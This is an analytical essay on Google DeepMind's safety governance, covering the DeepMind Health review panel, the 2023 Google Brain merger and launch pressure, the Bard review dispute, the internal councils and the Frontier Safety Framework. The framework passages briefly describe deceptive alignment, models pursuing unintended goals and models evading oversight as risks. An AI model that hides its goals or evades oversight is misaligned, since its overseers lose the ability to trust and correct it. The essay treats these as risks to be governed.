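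The reviewers still could not tell the public how DeepMind Health meant to make money. They had seen no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts restricted how DeepMind could use the data. But the unit might have been hoping to profit in other countries, promote Google's cloud storage or improve Alphabet's reputation. TechCrunch reported that hospital trusts were getting Streams essentially free for the first five years. A hospital that relies on a free app may find it hard to switch once it has to pay, so the reviewers wanted DeepMind to keep its systems compatible with other suppliers'.

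They then asked how far DeepMind Health could "insulate itself" if Alphabet told it to break a promise. A new chief executive might also drop the promises. The law would still protect patients, but much of what the panel had praised was voluntary, including the publication of contracts and the panel itself. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet and what data it could ever transfer. They also asked it to find ways to make its public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owner.

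DeepMind Health's website promised that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but this already looked doubtful because the mammography project was going to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers thought Google's cloud was secure and saw nothing sinister in this, but they asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

Dominic King, who led DeepMind Health's clinical work, welcomed the report. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) said that the panel's robust challenges "make us better". DeepMind had also just appointed three new reviewers, and its health managers gave no sign that they expected the panel to close within months.

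### The move to Google Health

*Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced on 13 November 2018 that the Streams team would join Google. It said the team would stay in London under King, and that Google's scale would help turn Streams into an AI assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere. DeepMind would keep doing medical research. The announcement did not mention the panel, but Research Professional News reported that DeepMind would disband it.

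DeepMind's reason was that the panel was too focused on the UK. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* quoted the company as saying that the panel was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. The panel consisted largely of people who knew the NHS and British public life, and they would have been poorly placed to answer some questions about hospitals in other countries. That was a reason to add members or set up a second panel, but a weak reason to end scrutiny of hospitals that were still using Streams, especially since the reviewers had written their principles to apply in any country.

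Critics also said that DeepMind was going back on its word about Google. In July 2017 a spokeswoman had assured Digital Health News that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google products or services (*DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, 2017). Now Streams was to become a Google product. A company spokesperson replied in MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* that the contracts and their strict rules on patient data were unchanged and that the hospitals still decided how the data could be used.

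The reply answered the legal worry quite well. Google could not lawfully use Royal Free patients' records to target advertisements just because the app had a new owner. But the reply did not address the complaint about the promise, which many people had understood to mean that Google would have nothing to do with their medical data. DeepMind could have avoided part of the argument by explaining what it was promising, as the reviewers had asked it to do in June.

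The transfer took until September 2019. Suleyman, who had founded the panel, had confirmed a month earlier that he was on leave, according to Business Insider's *Google is finally absorbing a healthcare business*, so he was no longer there to argue for a new one. DeepMind said that Google Health would continue working with trusts including the Royal Free and Imperial College Healthcare. The Streams staff continued their work under new management, as the Responsibility team would in 2026, but nobody took over the reviewers' job. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts, both of which DeepMind had done. Huppert later wrote that neither DeepMind nor Google Health had used an equivalent approach since.

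### What free speech cost the reviewers

Members of the confidential 2014 board may also have asked about Alphabet's control, perhaps more forcefully, but outsiders cannot know. The health panel published its question, so when Google took over Streams five months later, journalists and patients could compare the company's decision with a specific warning. The panel could also publish an audit that DeepMind had not chosen and check a year later whether the company had fixed the problems. It published its reasoning too, which allowed critics to challenge it, and medConfidential could not have made its objection otherwise.

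But the reviewers' freedom to speak limited what they could learn. Huppert wrote that because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, nobody could tell them about Alphabet-level matters that required one. They had wide access to DeepMind Health but little to the company that would decide its future. A board bound by confidentiality could in principle have heard about a reorganization in time to object, though its members could not have warned the public.

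Some of the panel's discussions may also have been tenser than its public reports suggest. In 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* summarized a Wall Street Journal report that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The panel's 2018 report is blunt about DeepMind's independence but includes little about the other two concerns. Huppert called the panel "a mixed bag". He thought it had improved DeepMind Health but had not lasted long enough or become well enough known to win the public's trust.

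## The 2023 merger with Google Brain and the turn to products

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 because it wanted to catch up with OpenAI and could no longer support two labs building the same kind of model. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. Pichai declared a "code red" and asked Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help review the company's AI plans. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year, citing a slide presentation it had seen and two people who knew the plans.

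### Faster approvals

The Advanced Technology Review Council, which Google had offered DeepMind's founders in 2021 in place of independence, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Its members included Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, and Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and president of global affairs. The council reviewed plans for products that Google hoped to show at its May conference.

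Walker also met research and safety executives on the council to tell them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track projects. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, describes the meeting. The Times drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. For this meeting, it had a recording of Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, telling her staff about it. Gennai, who had attended, said Walker asked the executives for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of them said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, though it gives Walker's words only as Gennai retold them.

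The company's top lawyer told the executives who were supposed to review DeepMind's work that the chief executive had already set the priority.

Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms, according to a Times report repeated by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Six current and former Google and Meta employees described pressure to move faster for the Inquirer article. According to the slides, Google would prioritize accuracy and safety in its planned chatbot search. For other products, it would accept a lower bar and try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google spokesperson Lily Lin said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

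Faster review was not necessarily worse, since some of the old delays had little to do with safety. One former employee told Bloomberg that Google's engineers had found it hard to get access to the company's own best models. But some products also had to meet a lower standard than before.

### The Bard review

Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, a month before the merger, so GDM's reviewers had no part in the launch. Bloomberg's investigation, reprinted by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), is still the most detailed public account of Google's safety reviewers advising against a release. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and read internal documents. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on how to land a plane would regularly have led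 to a crash. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

Two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in March. Two people whom the Times described as familiar with the process said that the team members had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said that she overruled the evaluation. The two outlets may have shared some sources, so their reports may not independently confirm each other.

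Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. In her statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had kept the release limited because of the internal debates.

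Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers were only advisers. That is hard to reconcile with Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated summary in which reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" the application under review. Google called the summary a high-level picture and noted that each review is unique, so experiments may have been an exception. Such an exception would have been convenient for Google, whose leaders, according to Bloomberg's sources, had decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment.

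In December, Gennai had prepared her team for compromises. Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. Engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

Google had been more cautious with Meena, an earlier chatbot similar to Bard. It announced Meena in 2020 and then judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the Times. This is a rare case of Google holding back a model over safety concerns, though it is unclear from the article whether the reviewers or the executives made the decision. Bard raised much the same concerns three years later, but by then a competitor had a popular chatbot.

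Bloomberg's sources also said that safety staff had been told not to obstruct or try to kill the new AI tools. A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles. Google's responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including the head of governance and programs.

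### Limits on research papers

Before the merger, Google had also restricted what its researchers could publish about the risks of AI. In 2020, Reuters reported on a "sensitive topics" review for research papers. According to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, internal reviewers had demanded changes to at least three AI papers to keep them from casting Google's technology in a negative light. Google Research executives promised staff a new questionnaire to assess projects for risk, and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

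Another dispute involved a paper by El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor who worked part-time at Google. The paper argued that the largest models carry unusual privacy and security risks. The Times reported that Google refused to let him publish it in January 2022 and that its reviewers asked for substantial changes. In Bloomberg's milder account, the company questioned his use of its name and he volunteered to remove the name. He released the paper through the École Polytechnique and resigned in early 2023.

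These cases involved Google Research, not DeepMind, but they show what Google was willing to require. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary in 2023, except at Google Cloud and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Research papers had to go through review, so a Google scientist needed permission to warn the public about large language models, while a team could often launch a product that used one without any ethics review.

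### Why two labs became one

Google's technical reason for the merger was that training a large language model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and the company was dividing its supply among separate projects. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Dean recalled writing in a one-page memo that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain had language models, other groups in Brain and Google Research had models that handled images as well as text, and DeepMind had its own models of both kinds, Chinchilla and Flamingo. Google was also dividing its best people among these projects. Dean proposed a single effort to train one model, and named it Gemini, Latin for "twins", after the two labs.

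Koray Kavukcuoglu described the same change from DeepMind's side in a Google video, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He said that AI research had been more academic ten years earlier, when exploring ideas mattered more than how a team was organized. Building a large model had since become a "focused operation" with many researchers on one project. Dean and Kavukcuoglu were looking back on their own success, but their reasoning is sound, because two half-sized efforts would probably have produced two weaker models.

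DeepMind's financial ties to Google had started to grow closer before the merger. In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would stop counting the lab among its "other bets" and include it in corporate costs, because other parts of the business were using its technology, Alba and Love reported.

Pichai and Hassabis announced the merger on 20 April, the day after Bloomberg published its report on Bard. They gave it two aims, faster progress and safer systems. Pichai set out the new reporting lines:

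- Hassabis, as chief executive of GDM, would lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems.
- Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai. His first project was a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of data. Two people told Bloomberg that he would no longer manage large teams.
- James Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society, took over Google Research, including its work on responsible AI.

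The merger served the first aim by creating a new organization with pooled staff and computers. It did much less for the second. Google Research's responsible AI specialists stayed outside the new unit, so they reported to someone who was not in charge of Gemini, but they were also further from the people building it.

Hassabis presented the merger to his staff with enthusiasm. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* reports that insiders later told The Information he was "deeply frustrated" by the merger and the focus on commercial AI, and that he had considered leaving Google beforehand. He has stayed positive in public. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) reports that on a podcast in April 2026 he attributed GDM's faster pace to Brain's computing, DeepMind's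 research culture and a return to working like a startup.

### Product duties move into the lab

Gemini was the first step in the turn to products. Its developers wanted people to use it from the start because they would improve it based on that use. Dean compared it to Google's search engine, where engineers learn what isn't working from how users behave. Safety reviewers therefore have no finished model to judge. Each new version may behave differently, and a problem may appear only when millions of people use it in ways nobody tested.

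In April 2024 Google moved the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research to GDM. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that the Responsible AI teams in Research would also move, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had already moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central group outside GDM, and was investing more in testing there. Pichai also said the company was standardizing launch requirements for AI features.

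Earlier that year, Google had paused Gemini's image generation after the model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, some of which Pichai called "completely unacceptable", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. It made sense to put people who study such failures near the people who train the model. Standard launch requirements were also an improvement on reviews that teams could skip. But the transferred reviewers now worked for Hassabis, who was responsible for delivering Gemini, and Pichai did not say whether they could refuse a launch.

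In October 2024 the team that ran the Gemini app also joined GDM. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) wrote that the move would improve feedback, speed up the deployment of new models in the app, and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the stage at which developers teach a trained model how to respond to users. He did not mention safety review. Until then GDM had supplied a model to a consumer team elsewhere in Google, which could at least in principle object that the model wasn't ready. Now Hassabis ran both GDM and the app team, one of the main users of its models. The move gave GDM's reviewers a more direct view of how people used the model, but it also gave GDM a stronger reason to release the next one quickly.

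Kavukcuoglu later became chief AI architect for the whole company while remaining GDM's chief technology officer. Fortune (2026) gave both titles when it reported his promotion that August. Google did not publicly attach any safety duty to the architect's post. The post gave a leading builder of the models a role across Alphabet, whose products were due to use them. A reviewer could take him a problem that involved both a model and its use in a product, but he would have more to lose from a delay.

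### Pressure after the merger

In May 2024, one day after OpenAI announced a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, Google launched AI Overviews, which puts written answers at the top of some search results. The feature soon made embarrassing suggestions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (2024). The timing suggests competition but is weak evidence that Google rushed its review, since it had a conference that week anyway.

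Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees for that article. PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, says some researchers were frustrated at having to follow guidelines they felt their superiors had forced on them. Two sources described fatigue, made worse by Gemini's troubles. This is better evidence of low morale than of weak safety review, since researchers can resent sensible rules and their frustration shows that the guidelines had some effect. Hassabis told Bloomberg that generative AI behaved differently from normal technology products and called the experience "an interesting learning curve for all of us".

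The pace did not let up. In February 2025 Brin told employees in an internal memo that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity (Fortune, 2026). A year and a half later, an engineer who had long worked such weeks told Nolan (2026) that people burn out when it is constantly crunch time. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former one for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

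Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, which three engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed on the company's failure to prioritize coding. Google said the model was in testing and acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding. None of them described a safety objection, so the delay is not good evidence that reviewers can hold back a model. It does show that GDM will miss a deadline when a model isn't competitive enough.

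### Reviewers beside the builders

The main argument for putting reviewers next to builders is that they can step in earlier. Before training, a reviewer can ask engineers to remove dangerous material from the data. During training, the reviewer can test early versions and warn the team about worrying abilities. In post-training, engineers can still teach the model to refuse certain requests. Once the model is finished, the team can mostly only add filters and warnings, limit who can use it, or delay the launch. In a statement to the US Senate, Tulsee Doshi of Google described policies to guide development that drew on harms identified early in research and ethics review.

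Bard supports this argument, because the reviewers submitted their evaluation the month it launched, when there was little left to change. Bloomberg's sources also said that Google had isolated the teams working on new AI features, so other employees had trouble seeing what the company was building. A reviewer working with the Bard engineers the previous autumn might have improved the chatbot.

But people who work beside the builders also share their deadlines and often their managers. A former Google employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this had affected a performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, said ethics staff are there to say when something isn't ready for the public, "and so you are slowing down the process". Someone who has spent months fixing a model with its engineers may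 also find it hard to tell them it still isn't good enough.

Microsoft had already tried something similar. In October 2022 it moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and the few who remained joined the daily meetings of the team building its Bing chatbot. They could contribute there but had no say over the release date. They documented their remaining concerns after the launch, and Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023, according to Communications Today. The company said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

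Separating reviewers from developers would not have been enough either. Gennai's reviewers were in a different group from the engineers who built Bard, but this made little difference because her superiors had the final decision and wanted to launch. The 2023 reviewers apparently had no independence to lose, so it is hard to blame the 2024 transfers for removing it, though the transfers did make it less likely that a separate group would gain it later.

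It would be better to separate the people who test a model and help fix it, who should work closely with its builders, from those who decide on its release, who should answer to someone who doesn't need the launch. Google partly did this in 2024 by putting some responsibility staff in Google DeepMind and others in Trust and Safety. But according to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves model releases, so that decision stays inside the division that builds the models and runs the Gemini app.

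## The councils and the forum that approves Gemini releases

GDM's Launch Review forum approves the release of Gemini models. Google has said very little else about it. The *Progress Report* (2026), Google's regular account of its work on responsible AI, mentions the forum in part of one sentence. Three councils work alongside the forum, mostly as advisers: the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), the AGI Safety Council (ASC) and the AGI Futures Council. Google separately reviews the applications it builds on its models.

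### Approving models and approving products

The forum's effectiveness as a check on releases depends on who sits on it and who can overrule it, but Google discloses neither in its description. Google also doesn't say there how the members reach a decision or whether they have ever refused a release. The forum is part of the division that Kavukcuoglu now runs, so if he chairs it or can reverse its decisions, he is approving his own team's work. It may be a real check on him if some members answer to people outside GDM.

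The forum could have a lot of evidence to consider. Before a launch, Google evaluates a wide range of risks to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. Its Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacks Google's systems in ways standard tests might miss, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Another team tests new kinds of system, such as agents that act on a user's behalf. But Google does not explain whether the forum's members see the full results or a summary, or how long before the launch they see them.

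In September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear who made the decision. An effective release forum might well make such a decision, but so might a chief executive worried about bad publicity.

Google reviews applications differently, through its "launch infrastructure", centralized reviews by risk experts and several review forums specific to applications. In a statement published by the OECD, Google described a risk map that helps its teams identify which risks matter for a particular launch and what might reduce them. The map covers safety, privacy, security and problems such as content of unclear origin.

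Reviewing models and applications separately makes sense because some dangers exist only in the product. When Google added an agent to its Chrome browser, it required the agent to get the user's approval before making a purchase, posting on social media or using a password. It also added a second AI model that can block actions the user did not intend. Reviewers who saw only the underlying Gemini model could not have judged whether those controls worked.

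The two kinds of review leave a gap, however. Outside companies can build products directly on a Gemini model, and these products presumably do not go through Google's application reviews. For those products, the forum's decision may be the last one anybody at Google makes before the public uses the model. Application reviewers also have to work with whatever the forum accepted, and a dozen other products may be waiting for the same model.

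### The Responsibility and Safety Council

The RSC has a broader remit than the forum. *Responsibility & Safety*, a page on Google DeepMind's website, describes the RSC as a "longstanding internal review group" that evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. It could therefore examine a hospital partnership or a scientific program that GDM never intends to put in a Gemini product. According to the page, the RSC works by "advising and partnering with" the teams. In March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, GDM's chief operating officer, and Helen King, GDM's vice president of responsibility.

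GDM gives no founding date for the RSC. Belias (2024), then GDM's head of product policy and partnerships, used almost the same description in slides for a September 2024 event, so the stated mandate hardly changed over the following eighteen months. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, a machine-generated summary in a database of AI policy documents, refers to a "Responsible AI Council". This may be the RSC under another name, a different Google body or a mistake in the summary.

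The RSC probably grew out of DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee. That committee's best-known case was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2022 account of AlphaFold's release, DeepMind wrote that the committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Before making AlphaFold's predictions public, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity and bioethics. Researchers can use protein structures to develop medicines, and the worry was that someone might also use them to design something harmful.

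The AlphaFold case is good evidence that a review took place early enough to affect the release. It is weaker evidence of the reviewers' power, because DeepMind ended up sharing the predictions very widely, as its scientists had wanted. AlphaFold 3 shows how hard it is to identify a reviewer's influence from outside. In May 2024 GDM offered it through a website with limits on its use and withheld the code, which it released to academics that November after many scientists had complained. Caution about biology could explain the restrictions, but so could the interests of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which was using AlphaFold 3 commercially.

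Google's descriptions of the RSC give no example of it stopping a project. The RSC may have changed many projects without the public knowing, since early advice leaves little record and scientists don't usually announce that they dropped an experiment after a difficult meeting. GDM could show how often the RSC intervenes by publishing a yearly count of the projects it reviewed, changed and turned down, without naming them. The reviewers of DeepMind Health published far more than that with a part-time panel and a small budget.

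It is unclear whether the August 2026 reorganization changed the RSC's leadership. DIGITIMES reported that King's responsibility team was due to move from GDM to Google's global affairs organization in early September. If she has remained co-chair, one of the two people leading GDM's internal review group now works outside GDM. If she has left, Ibrahim, whose job is to keep the division running smoothly, may lead it alone or with somebody new. A change of co-chair would matter to a worried researcher because the co-chairs presumably decide what the council discusses.

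### Two councils for AGI

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who is now GDM's chief AGI scientist, leads the ASC. It studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, as Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, explained. They divided those risks into four areas:

- misuse, when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm;
- misalignment, when the system pursues a goal its developers did not intend;
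- accidents;
- structural risks, which arise from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact.

Legg has thought about AGI for longer than almost anyone at Google, and he helped negotiate the 2014 promise of an ethics board. His council is the closest GDM now has to that board in subject matter, but its members are insiders and its stated job is to make recommendations. GDM has not published a list of its members or a record of its recommendations.

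The AGI Futures Council is more senior. According to Google, it consists of members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors, and it gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and the management team. Some members must therefore be advising groups they belong to. This overlap can be useful, because a director who learns about a danger at the council can raise it at a board meeting, where directors have legal authority over the company. But the council's topics include large scientific projects, spreading the benefits of AGI and international standards as well as technical safety and security, so it could easily spend a whole meeting on something other than safety.

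The council is also separate from Alphabet's formal AI oversight. A shareholder filing published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, summarized Alphabet's position that AI oversight belongs to the full board and three of its committees: Audit; Risk and Compliance; and Compensation. The filing criticized Alphabet for removing human and civil rights from the audit committee's charter. Shareholders can read a committee's charter and object when it changes, but they cannot do the same for the AGI Futures Council unless Alphabet publishes a charter for it.

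| Body | Stated job | Power | Place in the company | Main things not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Reviews GDM's model launches | Approves releases | Inside GDM | Members, decision rule, refusals, who can overrule it |
| Application reviews | Review products built on the models | Google does not specify who can block a launch | Across Google | Who reviews what, and how often they object |
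| RSC | Reviews research, projects and collaborations | Advises; could approve some safety plans under the 2025 rules | Inside GDM | Other members, decisions, current chairs |
| ASC | Analyses risks from AGI | Recommends; could approve some safety plans under the 2025 rules | Inside GDM, led by Legg | Other members, recommendations |
| AGI Futures Council | Considers the opportunities and risks of AGI | Advises | Answers to Alphabet's board and Google's management | Names of members, meetings, advice |

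Little is public about how these bodies are connected. On its website, GDM says that the ASC works closely with the RSC, but it does not mention the forum. In its progress report's passage on governance forums, Google describes the forum and the AGI Futures Council but leaves out the RSC and the ASC. It also leaves out the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who were supposed to review DeepMind's work after the talks on independence failed in 2021.

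The RSC and ASC may advise on a model during development, with the forum deciding at the end. In that case, a written objection from the RSC might reach the forum and carry a lot of weight. Or the forum may have taken over launch work that the RSC used to do, leaving the council with research and partnerships. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, and the difference matters because the RSC can influence the forum's decision only if the forum hears from it.

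### The AI Principles

The RSC judges projects against Google's AI Principles. Google published them in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that the principles also guided its board's oversight of AI.

The 2018 text had seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and building systems that are safe and accountable to people. It also had a list of four applications that Google would not pursue:

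- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google removed the list in February 2025 and replaced the seven objectives with three broad themes: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new text still commits Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the revision, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Eleven years earlier, Hassabis and his co-founders had reportedly made a ban on military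 use a condition of selling DeepMind.

A list of forbidden applications is useful to a reviewer with little power. In 2024, an RSC member reviewing a weapons project could cite the rule and end the argument, however valuable the contract was. Since the revision, members have had to argue that such a project's risks are too high for its benefits, and an executive can disagree in good faith.

The old list was less strict than it sounds, though. Its first item already involved weighing benefits against harms, and its ban on weapons covered only technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The revision probably changed little for ordinary Gemini releases, because none of them was proposed as a weapon. Reviewers of these releases need rules about what a general-purpose model might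 help its users do, and GDM put those in a separate document.

### The Frontier Safety Framework, step by step

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covers only severe risks from Google DeepMind's most capable models. The latest version listed on the company's frontier safety page in late July was 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

GDM starts by working out how a model could contribute to a disaster and what the model would need to be able to do. It then sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the level of ability at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody added safeguards. Version 3.1 has five:

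- Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift: the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.
- Cyber uplift: the model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to have the same result.
- Harmful manipulation: the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. GDM calls this level exploratory.
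- Acceleration of AI research: people have used the model to develop AI, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
- Automation of AI research: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

None of these levels defines "severe" with a number, so reviewers have to decide how much damage counts as severe and how much of it an attacker could have done without generative AI.

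GDM then runs early-warning evaluations, tests of dangerous abilities designed to show how close a model is to a CCL. The testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that a determined user might have, because a model that looks harmless on its own can be dangerous with good software around it. They must do a full assessment before GDM first releases a new frontier model outside Google. For a later version, they repeat it only if the model has gained meaningful abilities and GDM believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. This saves effort on small updates, but GDM has to decide whether a new assessment is needed without having its results.

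GDM sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL. A model that crosses it may not be dangerous yet, but it or a successor could reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, GDM must analyse how close it is to the CCL, with help from internal and external experts as needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. Security mitigations make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse requests, monitoring how people use it and closing accounts.

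A response plan can also raise the alert threshold if Google DeepMind concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But a team close to a launch date could also raise the threshold to avoid a delay, so it matters who approves the plan. Google DeepMind does not name an approver in the current version.

Before releasing a model that has reached a CCL, GDM needs a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the "appropriate governance function" has to agree with it. GDM does not identify that function. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph about clearly allocated responsibilities, legal, compliance and safety reviews, and escalation procedures. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate because Google says it approves model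 releases, but no rule in the framework mentions it.

Reviewers may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, GDM's model adds less danger, because an attacker could use the rival's. This reasoning is valid for a single launch, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and each can truthfully claim its own release made little difference.

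The rules are also less strict inside Google. For misuse risks, GDM doesn't have to show that its deployment safeguards are adequate until an external release, and it can keep developing the model in the meantime. For AI research and misalignment risks, it must also show this before employees use the model for particularly risky internal work, such as automating AI research. GDM can skip the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk.

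### Four versions in two years

GDM has revised the framework three times since May 2024. The rules for what must happen before a release have become more detailed, but GDM named the people or bodies responsible in one version and later removed the names.

According to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the first version (17 May 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. GDM would write a response plan when a model tripped the early-warning tests, but it did not specify who would approve the plan. GDM aimed to evaluate its models every time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training. Version 3.1 has no such interval and ties the full assessment to the first external release.

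Version 2.0 (4 February 2025) added recommended security levels for the CCLs, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had already used the framework in its governance of Gemini 2.0. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* notes that this version also dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides the fact that its goals differ from its developers'. It was the clearest version about approval, listing the ASC, the RSC and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would review and approve a response plan. The ASC would also periodically check how GDM was applying the framework. So in early 2025, the two councils that GDM's website presents as advisers had some power to approve plans, at least on paper. But because the listed bodies were only examples, GDM could apparently choose which council to ask.

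In Version 3.0 (22 September 2025), GDM sharpened the definitions of the CCLs and extended its use of safety cases to some internal deployments. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it reviewed safety cases before external launches of models that had reached a relevant CCL. It would now also review them before large internal deployments of models that had reached the CCLs for AI research. This change was significant because a model that speeds up AI research could do much of its damage before any customer sees it.

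Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework (17 April 2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, identifies these levels and a higher security standard for misuse risks as the two main changes. GDM set the lower thresholds for weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but not for cyberattacks. It also added the short governance section in this version, but did not name the councils there.

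The wording of the release rule also changed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, summarizes the framework as barring broad deployment until an internal governance body approves a safety case. The rule in version 3.1 applies to external deployments generally, except small, low-risk ones. A public preview used by millions of people should need approval, even if Google has not yet declared the model generally available. This is an improvement, but a "function" could mean a council, a committee or one executive, and outsiders have less to hold GDM to than they had in February 2025.

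GDM may have dropped the names for an innocent reason. Companies reorganize often, and GDM would have to revise the framework each time a council merged or changed its name. It could avoid this by keeping a short list on its website and updating it when necessary.

### A model that trips the cyber alert

Suppose GDM trains a new flagship Gemini model under version 3.1. Five weeks before the planned launch, the model breaks into protected machines in a simulated company network often enough to cross the cyber alert threshold. The process would go roughly as follows.

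1. GDM tests the model before its first external release. Documented. The framework does not contain the score that triggers the alert.
2. The testers report the result to somebody with authority over the launch. Unknown. GDM refers to escalation procedures but does not describe them or give a deadline.
3. Experts assess how close the model is to the cyber CCL. Documented. GDM decides whether it needs outsiders.
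4. GDM writes a response plan. Documented. The approver is unknown, although under version 2.0 it could have been the RSC or the ASC.
5. If GDM concludes that the model has not reached the CCL, it treats the risk as acceptable for release. Documented. The model needs no safety case, and there is no lower cyber threshold to trigger a formal assessment of the remaining risk.
6. If GDM concludes that the model has reached the CCL, it must add safeguards, write a safety case and get approval from the governance function. Documented. The identity of that function is unknown.
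7. The Launch Review forum approves the release. Documented in the progress report. Whether its members see the response plan is unknown.
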